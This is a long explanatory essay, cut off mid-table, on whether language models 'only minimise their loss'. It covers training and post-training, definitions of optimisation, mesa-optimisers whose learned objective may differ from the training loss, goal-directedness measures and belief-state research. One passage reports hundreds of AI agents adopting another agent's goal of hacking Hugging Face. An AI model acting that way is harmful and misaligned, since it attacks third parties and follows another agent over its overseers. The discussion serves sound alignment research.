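# Do transformers simply optimise their loss? Training objectives and inner optimisation

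## The claim, and how a transformer is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind, and most of these models use a design called the transformer. Developers first train the network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the next piece of text. Many people conclude from this that a language model only predicts the next word, or only minimises its loss, and so cannot have aims of its own.

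Most readers encounter the claim through journalism. In *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works* (The Atlantic, June 2025), Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text without thinking, by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper responded in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She called the sentence "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for statements that mislead though they are rarely literally false.

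Piper's main point is that next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. To show what that stage produces on its own, Piper installed an untuned version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence instead of answering, and invented a president who resigned under fire. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued that too, with a rambling passage about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. A model with further training at least attempts the poem.

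A reader replied under the article that Harper had it right: "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." Later training shifts the distribution of predictions, the reader argued, but almost all the information in the model comes from the first stage. (Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks the slogan confuses levels of optimisation.)

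Piper and the reader agree on most of the facts about how developers build these models, but they disagree about how much the word "predictor" covers. That disagreement is hard to judge without knowing how a transformer is trained.

### From text to a loss

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains and runs a tiny transformer in 200 lines of Python. His guide to it, *microgpt*, describes every step. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* has cited the program as proof that humanity understands language models "perfectly well". Whether or not it proves this, the program is a good place to see the parts of a transformer.

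The program learns from about 32,000 first names. It splits each name into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. Here a token is either a single letter or a marker for the start and end of a name, which makes 27 possible tokens. Large models use fragments of words as tokens and have around 100,000 of them. The network consists of weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Karpathy's network has 4,192 weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions.

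A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to probabilities. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, it compares the current position with each earlier one and mixes in information from the earlier positions in proportion to how well they match. The other layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

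During training the right answer is already in the text, because the next token is sitting there. The log-loss at that position is:

log-loss = −ln p(next token | previous tokens)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. (The unit is the nat, which is used with the natural logarithm.) The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses. The name "emma" gives five predictions, one for each letter and one for the end of the name, and the program averages the five losses.

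Then the weights change. Suppose only three tokens are possible, the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second token comes next in the text. The loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. Each of the three scores has a slope, which is how fast the loss rises as that score rises. The slope equals the token's probability for a wrong token and the probability minus 1 for the right token, so the slopes are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Gradient descent moves each score slightly against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the scores change by −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02. The probabilities become roughly 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, and the loss drops to 1.13.

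In a real network nobody can move the scores directly, because they depend on the weights. A procedure called backpropagation therefore works backwards from the loss, applying the chain rule of calculus, until it has a slope for every weight. The update has the same form:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Karpathy's program uses a refinement of this rule, Adam, which keeps running averages of past slopes and uses them to set the size of each step. The program takes 1,000 steps, each on one name, whereas a large training run uses millions of tokens per step. The loss starts at about 3.3 (ln 27), the score for guessing evenly among 27 tokens, and ends near 2.37. This means the typical probability the network gives the right token rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11.

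Nobody programmed in the rules that names often begin with a consonant or that "q" tends to come before "u". Training moved the weights towards values that capture these regularities because those values lowered the loss. Pretraining, the first and longest stage for a large model, applies the same procedure to far more text. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), developers typically train modern models to minimise next-token log-loss on massive corpora.

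### What happens in use

Karpathy's file contains a second loop, which generates new names and differs from the training loop in ways that matter a good deal for the claim. The training loop looks up the true next token, computes the loss, works out the slopes and changes the weights. The generating loop calls the same network with its weights frozen. It draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds that token back in as the next input, and repeats until it draws the end marker. It computes no loss and makes no updates, and it has no correct next token to look up because the name is still being generated.

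The weights also stay fixed during ordinary use of a commercial chatbot, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Anything the model appears to learn from a chat is in the text of the conversation or in storage outside the network. A company may keep those chats and train a later version on them, but that is a separate training run. A developer can also measure a model's log-loss on finished text. In that case, a program outside the network calculates the loss, and the network runs as it would without the measurement.

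Developers often alter the distribution that training produced before drawing from it. Karpathy's generating loop sets a parameter called temperature to 0.5, which in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. People use these sharpened probabilities because the output reads better, but if the original ones matched how often each token really follows, the sharpened ones would have a worse log-loss on real text.

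### Training after pretraining

The models that people talk to have also had further training, called post-training. Verma (2026), in the practical book *What Broke & Why*, sorts post-training into three "lanes", which use chosen examples, human preferences, and tasks that a program can grade.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers assemble pairs of prompts and good responses and continue training the model with next-token loss. Karpathy describes this as swapping the documents for curated conversations, and says that "algorithmically, nothing changes". The examples can also be documents written by other models. Researchers at Anthropic report on the company's Alignment Science Blog that they have experimented with fine-tuning on such documents, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is.

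Preferences bring in a different objective. The model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ranking. A standard loss for it is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is its score for the response that people preferred, r₂ its score for the other, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. The language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, this step usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, so the quantity to maximise is roughly:

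average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where β sets how strongly the penalty counts. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model. In the account given by *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), it adjusts the language model's weights straight from the comparisons.

The third kind of training doesn't need a person to judge each answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows a published recipe that uses two sets of mathematics problems and a set of prompts with checkable instructions, and uses fixed rules to decide whether each response passes. For code, the check can be a unit test. The model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a reference text, and the update makes the tokens of the better-scoring attempts more probable. If every attempt at a problem fails, the scores don't distinguish them and the update has no direction, which Verma calls advantage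 collapse.

Developers combine these methods. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses a reward model for open-ended quality, which no fixed rule can grade. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams usually repeat the preference pipeline, revising the data, safety policies and reward models. Companies publish less about how they combine methods in their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) mentions post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and crowd workers who select preferred responses, but gives no formula.

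By the time a model reaches the public, it has been trained on several losses. This matters to the disagreement between Piper and the reader. The reader is right that the output keeps the same form throughout, a probability for each possible next token, but the meaning of that probability changes. After pretraining, a probability of 0.3 estimates how often the token follows such a passage in text that people wrote. After training on graded mathematics problems, it is closer to a setting for how often the network will write that token, and training pushed it to 0.3 based on whether answers passed. "Prediction" fits the first case much better than the second, although a penalty for drift keeps some connection between them.

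Neither Piper nor the reader gives a measurement to support their view of where the model's abilities come from. Piper credits almost all intelligent behaviour to the later stages of training, while the reader credits almost all information to the first. The GPT-2 demonstration can't settle the question, because GPT-2 differs from a current chatbot in size as well as in training. Lin observes that post-training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, instead of adding a detachable filter on top, so it seems doubtful that credit can be divided cleanly between the stages.

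### Four readings of the claim

"It only minimises its loss" can mean at least four things:

(a) Training lowers the loss.

(b) The running network carries out loss minimisation.

(c) The network pursues low loss as a goal.

(d) The network does nothing that deserves another description.

Reading (a) is about how the weights were produced, and it is true of pretraining. Karpathy's program prints the loss at every step, and the loss falls over the course of training. For a model that has also been through post-training, the statement has to include more than one objective.

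Reading (b) concerns what happens during a forward pass. The generating loop computes no loss, but it is only the program around the network, so this doesn't refute reading (b). The weights could still encode a procedure that reduces an error of its own, for instance on examples in the prompt. Finding out requires examining the network's internals.

The philosopher Ben Levinstein made two objections to reading (c) when ChatGPT was new. First, ChatGPT's training included feedback on how much people liked its answers, so it is unclear what the finished model would be optimising for. Second, even for a model fresh from pretraining, we know only that training found an algorithm that gets low loss on data like the training data, and such an algorithm "might not 'care' about loss at all". Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, yet it would be odd to say that a dog scratching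 its ear is trying to maximise its genetic fitness. So (c) doesn't follow from (a). This doesn't rule out a network coming to pursue its training signal, and whether models trained on reward could do so is an open question.

Reading (d) has serious defenders. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object that one could as well say the network only multiplies numbers. They argue that people prefer "predictor" because developers optimised the network for prediction, but developers then optimised it for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning it is now also a question answerer. They compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one.

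That argument depends on post-training, and it shows what a model is for, which doesn't settle whether the model has aims. Their other argument applies more widely. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the second can help someone whisk an egg. The explanation has to mention what each network has learned. Lin similarly argues that "next-token prediction" describes the mechanism accurately but is misleading as a complete account, because software can treat a model's output as an action, such as a database query, and feed the result back in. The whole loop then works as a controller, even though each call is still next-token prediction.

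The conclusion that language models have no aims of their own depends on reading (d), or something close to it. The evidence offered usually supports reading (a), which is not about what the trained network does. Reading (c) doesn't support the conclusion either, because a network that pursued low loss would have an aim.

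## What it means to optimise, and to have been optimised

In reading (a) of "it only minimises its loss", gradient descent does the minimising, while in readings (b) and (c) the running network does. The two meanings are easy to confuse in English because "optimised for prediction" and "optimises for prediction" differ by one letter.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what a system is optimised to do, called its purpose, and what it optimises for, called its goal. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but whether it also has a goal depends on how it works inside.

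*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A route planner that compares a thousand routes by travel time meets this definition. So does gradient descent, which searches through settings of the weights and has the loss written into its code. An image classifier usually doesn't meet it, although training optimised the classifier to make few errors. A trained network that meets the definition is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective (the mesa-objective) may differ from the loss.

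"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as an example of something that has a purpose but no goal. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't run a search. Its designer did the searching by considering possible lids.

The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which gives much of the credit to the AI researcher Abram Demski. Filan argues against defining a system as optimising a quantity whenever that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. By that definition, the cap would optimise for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver would optimise for Filan's bank balance, since Filan couldn't earn money without it.

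The test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a chess engine is playing to win, and an equally strong engine will take over if it crashes. Removing the first engine wouldn't change the result, even though that engine is clearly optimising.

### Definitions based on effects and behaviour

Looking inside a system is often hard, so several writers have tried to define optimisation from the outside. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by some set of preferences, and find the share that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. Then:

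optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. The score depends on whose preferences we use and on what we think would have happened without any optimisation. It also does not account for effort, as a reader objected in a comment on the post. A program that tries a million random options and keeps the best one also scores about 20 bits.

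Yudkowsky adds two conditions for treating something as a mind with preferences. Treating it that way must shorten our description of what it does, and there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. The bottle cap fails for the same reason, because "rigid object of a certain shape" covers everything it does. Filan accepts this but is uneasy that a definition based on our inability to predict behaviour mechanically fails once we have the source code and can compute that behaviour. Developers of language models are in that position, since they have the weights and can calculate every probability.

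Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at whole physical systems instead of searching for an optimiser. An optimising system tends to move from a broad set of starting points, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run, the later steps correct the error and the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if their data were changed in this way.

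A growing tree also qualifies as an optimising system, since it keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies weakly. Moving billiard balls don't, because a nudge changes where they come to rest. The bottle cap doesn't qualify because its target (water inside the bottle) is no smaller than its basin, and a drop of water outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint also considers an example closer to language models, a feed-forward network that identifies faces in images, and classifies it as an AI system but not an optimising system.

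The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. He called this taking the intentional stance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. Another AI agent had supplied the goal, so it is hard to argue that it belonged only to a human operator.

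MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Suppose a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed it is, we give cheese a utility of +1 and no cheese −1, and build a family of imaginary mice that want cheese but differ in competence:

probability of a move ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the move)

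When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. We pick the β that best predicts the real mouse, which here is ln 2, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

goal-directedness = average ln(probability the model gave to the actual move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)

For this mouse the result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. With several decisions, the scores add up. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. (MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.)

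They tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. A perfect agent's score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. Yudkowsky's count of bits also falls as the target grows, because a larger target covers a larger share of the possible outcomes.

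A low score can mean that a system lacks a goal or that it lacks the skill to reach one. Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that is meant to separate the two. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe the method as estimating what an agent can do in controlled settings, working out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and then measuring how much of its ability the agent uses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in language models, the result differs measurably from plain performance and carries over between tasks. That paper also probes the network for representations relevant to its goal.

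None of these is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

### Selection, control and stored answers

Part of the trouble may be that "optimisation" covers two activities, which Demski calls selection and control in *Selection vs Control* (2019), written partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only the final choice matters. Training a network works like this, since it doesn't matter how badly the early versions predict. A control process gets only one path through the world, so it can't try many options and keep the best. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to correct its course as it flies, and each correction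 affects what it can do next.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski doesn't think this is obviously right, because it excludes thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles, some of which pursue complicated outcomes in complicated surroundings. A powerful controller with no internal search could still steer towards the wrong thing and do serious damage, though not by explicitly planning to deceive anyone. Many strong controllers do contain a search. A chess program, for example, chooses each move in a single real game by examining many imaginary ones.

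Demski ends up unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system. *Two senses of “optimizer”* discusses a related distinction between programs whose target lies inside the computer and systems whose target lies outside it. Gradient descent's target is inside the computer, because it looks for a good set of numbers.

The other distinction is between direct optimisation, which works out a good answer afresh for each problem, and amortised optimisation, which relies on work done earlier. Amos (2022) describes amortised methods as using learning to predict the solutions to similar problems, which can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one from scratch. Flint's square-root program is direct, because it starts from a guess and improves it. An amortised version would train a network on thousands of numbers and their roots, after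 which the network would return an approximate root for a new number in one pass.

The researcher Beren Millidge brought this distinction into discussions of AI safety. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a summary by another writer, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with people in between because we recall familiar answers and work out unfamiliar ones. On this view, the obvious description of a pretrained language model is amortised, since training did the computationally intensive work of finding a function and a forward pass evaluates that fixed function. That description could be incomplete, because the function might itself contain steps that solve a problem directly.

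### Five cases

The definitions agree on some things and disagree sharply on others, as the table shows for five cases. Some verdicts come directly from the works, and the others follow from applying their definitions. The lookup table is imaginary. It lists a perfect move for every chess position, whereas real tables of this kind cover only endgames with a few pieces left.

| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Lookup table of perfect chess moves | Chess engine with tree search | Gradient descent |
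|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search with an explicit objective | No | No: a target but no search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bits of optimisation, with no simpler description available | No: "rigid object" is simpler | Doubtful: the switching rule is simpler | Yes, many bits | Yes, many bits | Yes, many bits |
| Robust movement towards a small target | No | Yes, together with the room and heater | Yes, together with the game | Yes, together with the game | Yes, together with the computer |
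| A goal helps predict behaviour | No: it has only one option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selection or control | Neither | Control | Control | Control, with selection inside | Selection |
| Direct or amortised | Neither | Neither, though a fixed rule is closer to amortised | Amortised | Mostly direct | Direct |

Gradient descent is an optimiser by every definition. That doesn't make the network it produces an optimiser, any more than the designer's search makes the bottle cap one.

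If the chess engine and the lookup table both play perfectly and choose the same moves, nobody could tell them apart by watching their games, so a definition based on behaviour has to treat them alike. Hubinger and colleagues would call only the engine an optimiser. The table contains the results of optimisation, since somebody had to work out the moves, but playing from it only requires looking them up.

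This difference can matter when the goal changes. Suppose the players now have to lose as quickly as possible. A programmer can change the sign of the engine's scoring rule, and the same search will look for bad moves, but someone would have to rewrite the lookup table entry by entry.

### Every system maximises something

All of these definitions face an old objection, which is that any system perfectly maximises a function that equals 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues raise the point about what they call the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Arguably, even a brick has an objective in this sense.

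McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They model a system as something that receives inputs and produces outputs, and ask whether it acts as though it were pursuing some goal as well as possible, given some beliefs about the world. Every system can be interpreted this way. If the system is deterministic, at least one interpretation makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. To construct this interpretation, they assume the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently rule out success. The formal treatment is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

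The result applies to any language model that always outputs its most probable token, because such a model is deterministic. It is therefore the unique optimiser of something. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure gives every deterministic policy the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs wouldn't tell us much.

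The statement that a model maximises some function is true but uninformative, since the same is true of people and bricks. It doesn't support the view that the model has aims, or the view that it is "only" maximising a function. To make the statement informative, we have to restrict which functions count, and there are at least three ways to do that.

One option is to require an explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues do. A brick then doesn't count as an optimiser, because it contains no representation of behaving like a brick. The requirement works well for programs that people wrote, where we can point to the line of code that holds the objective, but it is much harder to apply to a trained network, whose parameters are unlabelled numbers. Filan hoped for a definition that would let someone inspect a system's workings and determine whether it was optimising, but wrote in a later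 review of the bottle-cap post that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had developed one. It is also uncertain whether this is the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

Another is to require that a small change can redirect the system to a new target. Flint calls this retargetability and uses it to compare optimising systems, without making it part of the definition. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor. The requirement rules out the trivial function "do what I in fact do", which has no separate target to change. But a thermostat passes easily, since turning the dial changes its target, while a tree does rather badly even though it keeps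 growing towards its full size after many kinds of damage. Requiring retargetability would therefore exclude some systems that steer strongly towards a fixed end.

Chatbots make this test harder to interpret. A few words in the prompt can switch a model from defending a proposal to attacking it, with no change to the weights. That looks like retargeting, but the behaviour alone doesn't tell us whether it comes from a general process that works towards whatever target the prompt names or from many separate habits that different prompts set off.

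The last is to require that the objective predict what the system will do in new situations. The trivial function fails this test because we have to see the behaviour before we can write the function down. If a mouse has always found its cheese on the left, "it wants cheese" and "it turns left" both predict every move so far, but they give different predictions when the cheese is moved to the right.

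This seems the best of the three for deciding whether a system has a goal, but a measurement in familiar situations can't settle the question. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement can change when the situations change, and suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a theoretical result that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes, among other things, that the agent is a perfect maximiser whose behaviour carries over perfectly to new environments, and real systems fall well short of that.

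Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such test can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other, but the measure correctly gives that mouse a score of 0. Their point about how specifically to describe a goal is more serious. We can ask whether a tennis player wants to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour, and the player's behaviour may fit all of these. More experiments can eliminate some candidates, but somebody has to choose which candidates to test. Some candidates are still better than others. If the player keeps trying just as hard after the hour is up, "win within an hour" was wrong.

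For a language model, the right test depends on the reading. Testing reading (b), that the running network carries out loss minimisation, means looking for a quantity inside the network and a process that reduces it. Reading (c), that the network pursues low loss, is better treated as a prediction that the network will write whatever gets a lower loss, even when that differs from the kind of text it learned to write.

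## What low log-loss demands of a network and what it leaves open

Reading (a), that training lowers the loss, is true of pretraining, but it is less clear how much we can infer about a network from its low loss. We can answer part of this exactly, because expected log-loss is the sum of two terms and the network can affect only one.

### The avoidable part of the loss

Suppose that after a given passage the next token is x with probability q(x), and the network gives that token a probability of p(x). The average log-loss over many continuations of the passage is −Σ q(x) ln p(x), where the sum runs over every possible token. Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) ln q(x) gives:

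expected log-loss = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

The first term is the entropy of the text at that point, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the network. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's probabilities from the true ones, which equals −Σ q(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)). Since ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive number t, Σ q(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)) is at most Σ (p(x) − q(x)), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it equals zero only when p and q agree on every token.

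If a passage continues with one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the entropy of the next token is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats. This is the minimum expected loss, and a network reaches it only by assigning the tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A network that assigns each token 0.5 has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of which 0.082 is avoidable. A network that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher loss, 0.765 nats, even though it ranks the tokens correctly.

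The best predictor therefore assigns the true conditional probabilities. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that if the data come from a distribution Q, the model with the lowest expected loss is Q itself. This holds for new text from the same source as the training text. Most long passages appear only once in any fixed collection, so a network could reach the lowest possible loss on that collection by memorising it and giving a probability of 1 to whatever came next. Such a network could do very badly on new text, so developers also measure the loss on text kept out of training.

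### Why prediction can take more than word statistics

For a context of two or three words, a table of how often each word comes next could supply the true conditional probabilities. But a network usually has to predict the next token of a long passage that nobody has written before, so there are no counts to use and it has to work out the probabilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the view that a network trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, on the grounds that predicting a text can be harder than producing it. He suggested that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a network given only "8633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky granted that GPT models won't manage this for primes of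 any significant size.

Ordinary text has the same feature. The next number in the results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment came out. A good predictor also has to anticipate which mistakes a person is likely to make, which the person doesn't need to do to make them. Yudkowsky concluded that GPT models are predictors, not imitators, and that their training task is harder than "being an actual human".

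Most people who replied accepted that the task has no ceiling at human level, but several disputed the rest. One objected that the comparison with being human makes little sense, because perfectly predicting the signals from a human retina is also a task of unlimited difficulty. We would therefore have to say how well each task must be done, and by that standard neither people nor GPT-4 can do the other's task. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation caps ability.

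The same critic's stronger objection was that we can infer little about what a network with limited resources will learn from what would minimise its loss. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, but that explains almost nothing about them. Another reader expected the network to memorise or neglect the hardest sequences during training, because it could improve on so many easier ones. A third saw no reason to think that these architectures could ever predict that well.

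These objections leave Yudkowsky's narrower point standing. The loss doesn't stop favouring better predictions once a network matches the authors of its training text, but whether a particular network gets past them depends on its size, data and training. (Whether a network that predicts well also wants to is a separate matter.)

Finzi and colleagues used small experiments to test the gap between producing data and predicting it. They generated a random row of 32 zeros and ones and applied a fixed rule to it four times, each time updating every cell based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The network received the starting row with h cells missing and had to predict the final row. The generating program has the whole starting row, so it has nothing to infer. The network's loss fell to h bits, which is the information in h unknown cells, but the computation needed to reach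 that loss grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possible starting rows and eliminating those that conflict with the part of the final row already visible.

In an easier version, the data were sequences of eight symbols, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol. The network received these probabilities for some symbols and had to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. It first learned to use the given probabilities and later learned to estimate the missing ones, and its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. The network learned to estimate even though the program that generated the sequences has no estimation step.

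Computing power also affects how much of the loss a network can avoid. A good pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long string, so the string has no more entropy than the seed, and almost all the loss on it is avoidable in principle. But without the seed, no feasible computation is believed to predict the string appreciably better than chance, so a network will not avoid that loss in practice.

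### Belief states

If a good predictor has to infer things that the text leaves out, we might find the results of that inference inside the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for them in a transformer trained on an artificial source whose ideal predictor they could calculate exactly.

The source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and writes three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then writes the token that belongs to its state with probability 0.85, or either of the others with probability 0.075 each. The transformer sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep track of how probable each hidden state is. Bayes' rule gives the update after each token:

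new probability of state j ∝ Σ (old probability of state i) × (probability of moving from i to j and writing the observed token)

Suppose the three states start out equally likely. After an A, their probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the probabilities first change to about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11 because the state may have moved. Weighting each state by its chance of writing a B then gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Shai and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does, and proposes an extra training method to help transformers learn such summaries.

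Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of those numbers that best matched the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared in that projection.

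A regression with 64 inputs might produce a pattern by chance, so they ran several checks. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A second source of training data tested whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. This source generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal predictor passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² =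 0.31). Training on the next token can produce this because a distinction that makes no difference now may matter a few tokens later, and a network that had discarded it would then predict worse. Here the beliefs were spread over several layers, none of which contained them all.

These sources had at most five hidden states, and the 2024 experiment didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs the regression found. Later papers address both limits and also study other architectures. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. Some of these representations need far fewer dimensions than an ordinary model with hidden states would.

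Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tried to change the beliefs of the 2024 network. If the network uses the directions that the regression found, pushing its internal state along them should change its predictions as Bayes' rule implies. Pushing along the directions from ordinary regression had virtually no effect, although this regression recovered the beliefs almost perfectly. Over 90% of its weight was on a direction in which the network's activity hardly varied. A regression that penalised large weights had an error about 40 times larger and produced a visibly distorted triangle, but pushing along its directions changed the predictions mostly as expected. The network does seem to use something like belief states, but they are less exact than the near-perfect fit suggested.

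There is much less evidence from real language models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that form a triangle or a similar shape, without knowing what the hidden states might be. In 5 of 13 candidates, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five, which appears to track grammatical person, also did well when Levinson steered the model towards the shape's corners. It scored 0.42, while a randomly assembled group scored 0.36. Its predictive advantage disappeared away from the corners, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right.

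### Equal loss, different rules

Even a perfect loss doesn't determine how a network computes its answers. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task with the random bits perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs in the linear form they found in trained networks. The hand-built and trained networks can give the same answers to every input. In other cases, networks agree on all the training text but differ on other inputs.

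Suppose each line of the training text is a string of brackets followed by Y or N. One network has learned to write Y when there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Another writes Y when the brackets are properly nested, so that each closing bracket matches one opened earlier.

| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | In the training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Y | Y | Yes |
| (()) | Y | Y | Yes |
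|() | Y | Y | Yes |
| (() | N | N | Yes |
|) | N | N | Yes |
| )( | Y | N | No |

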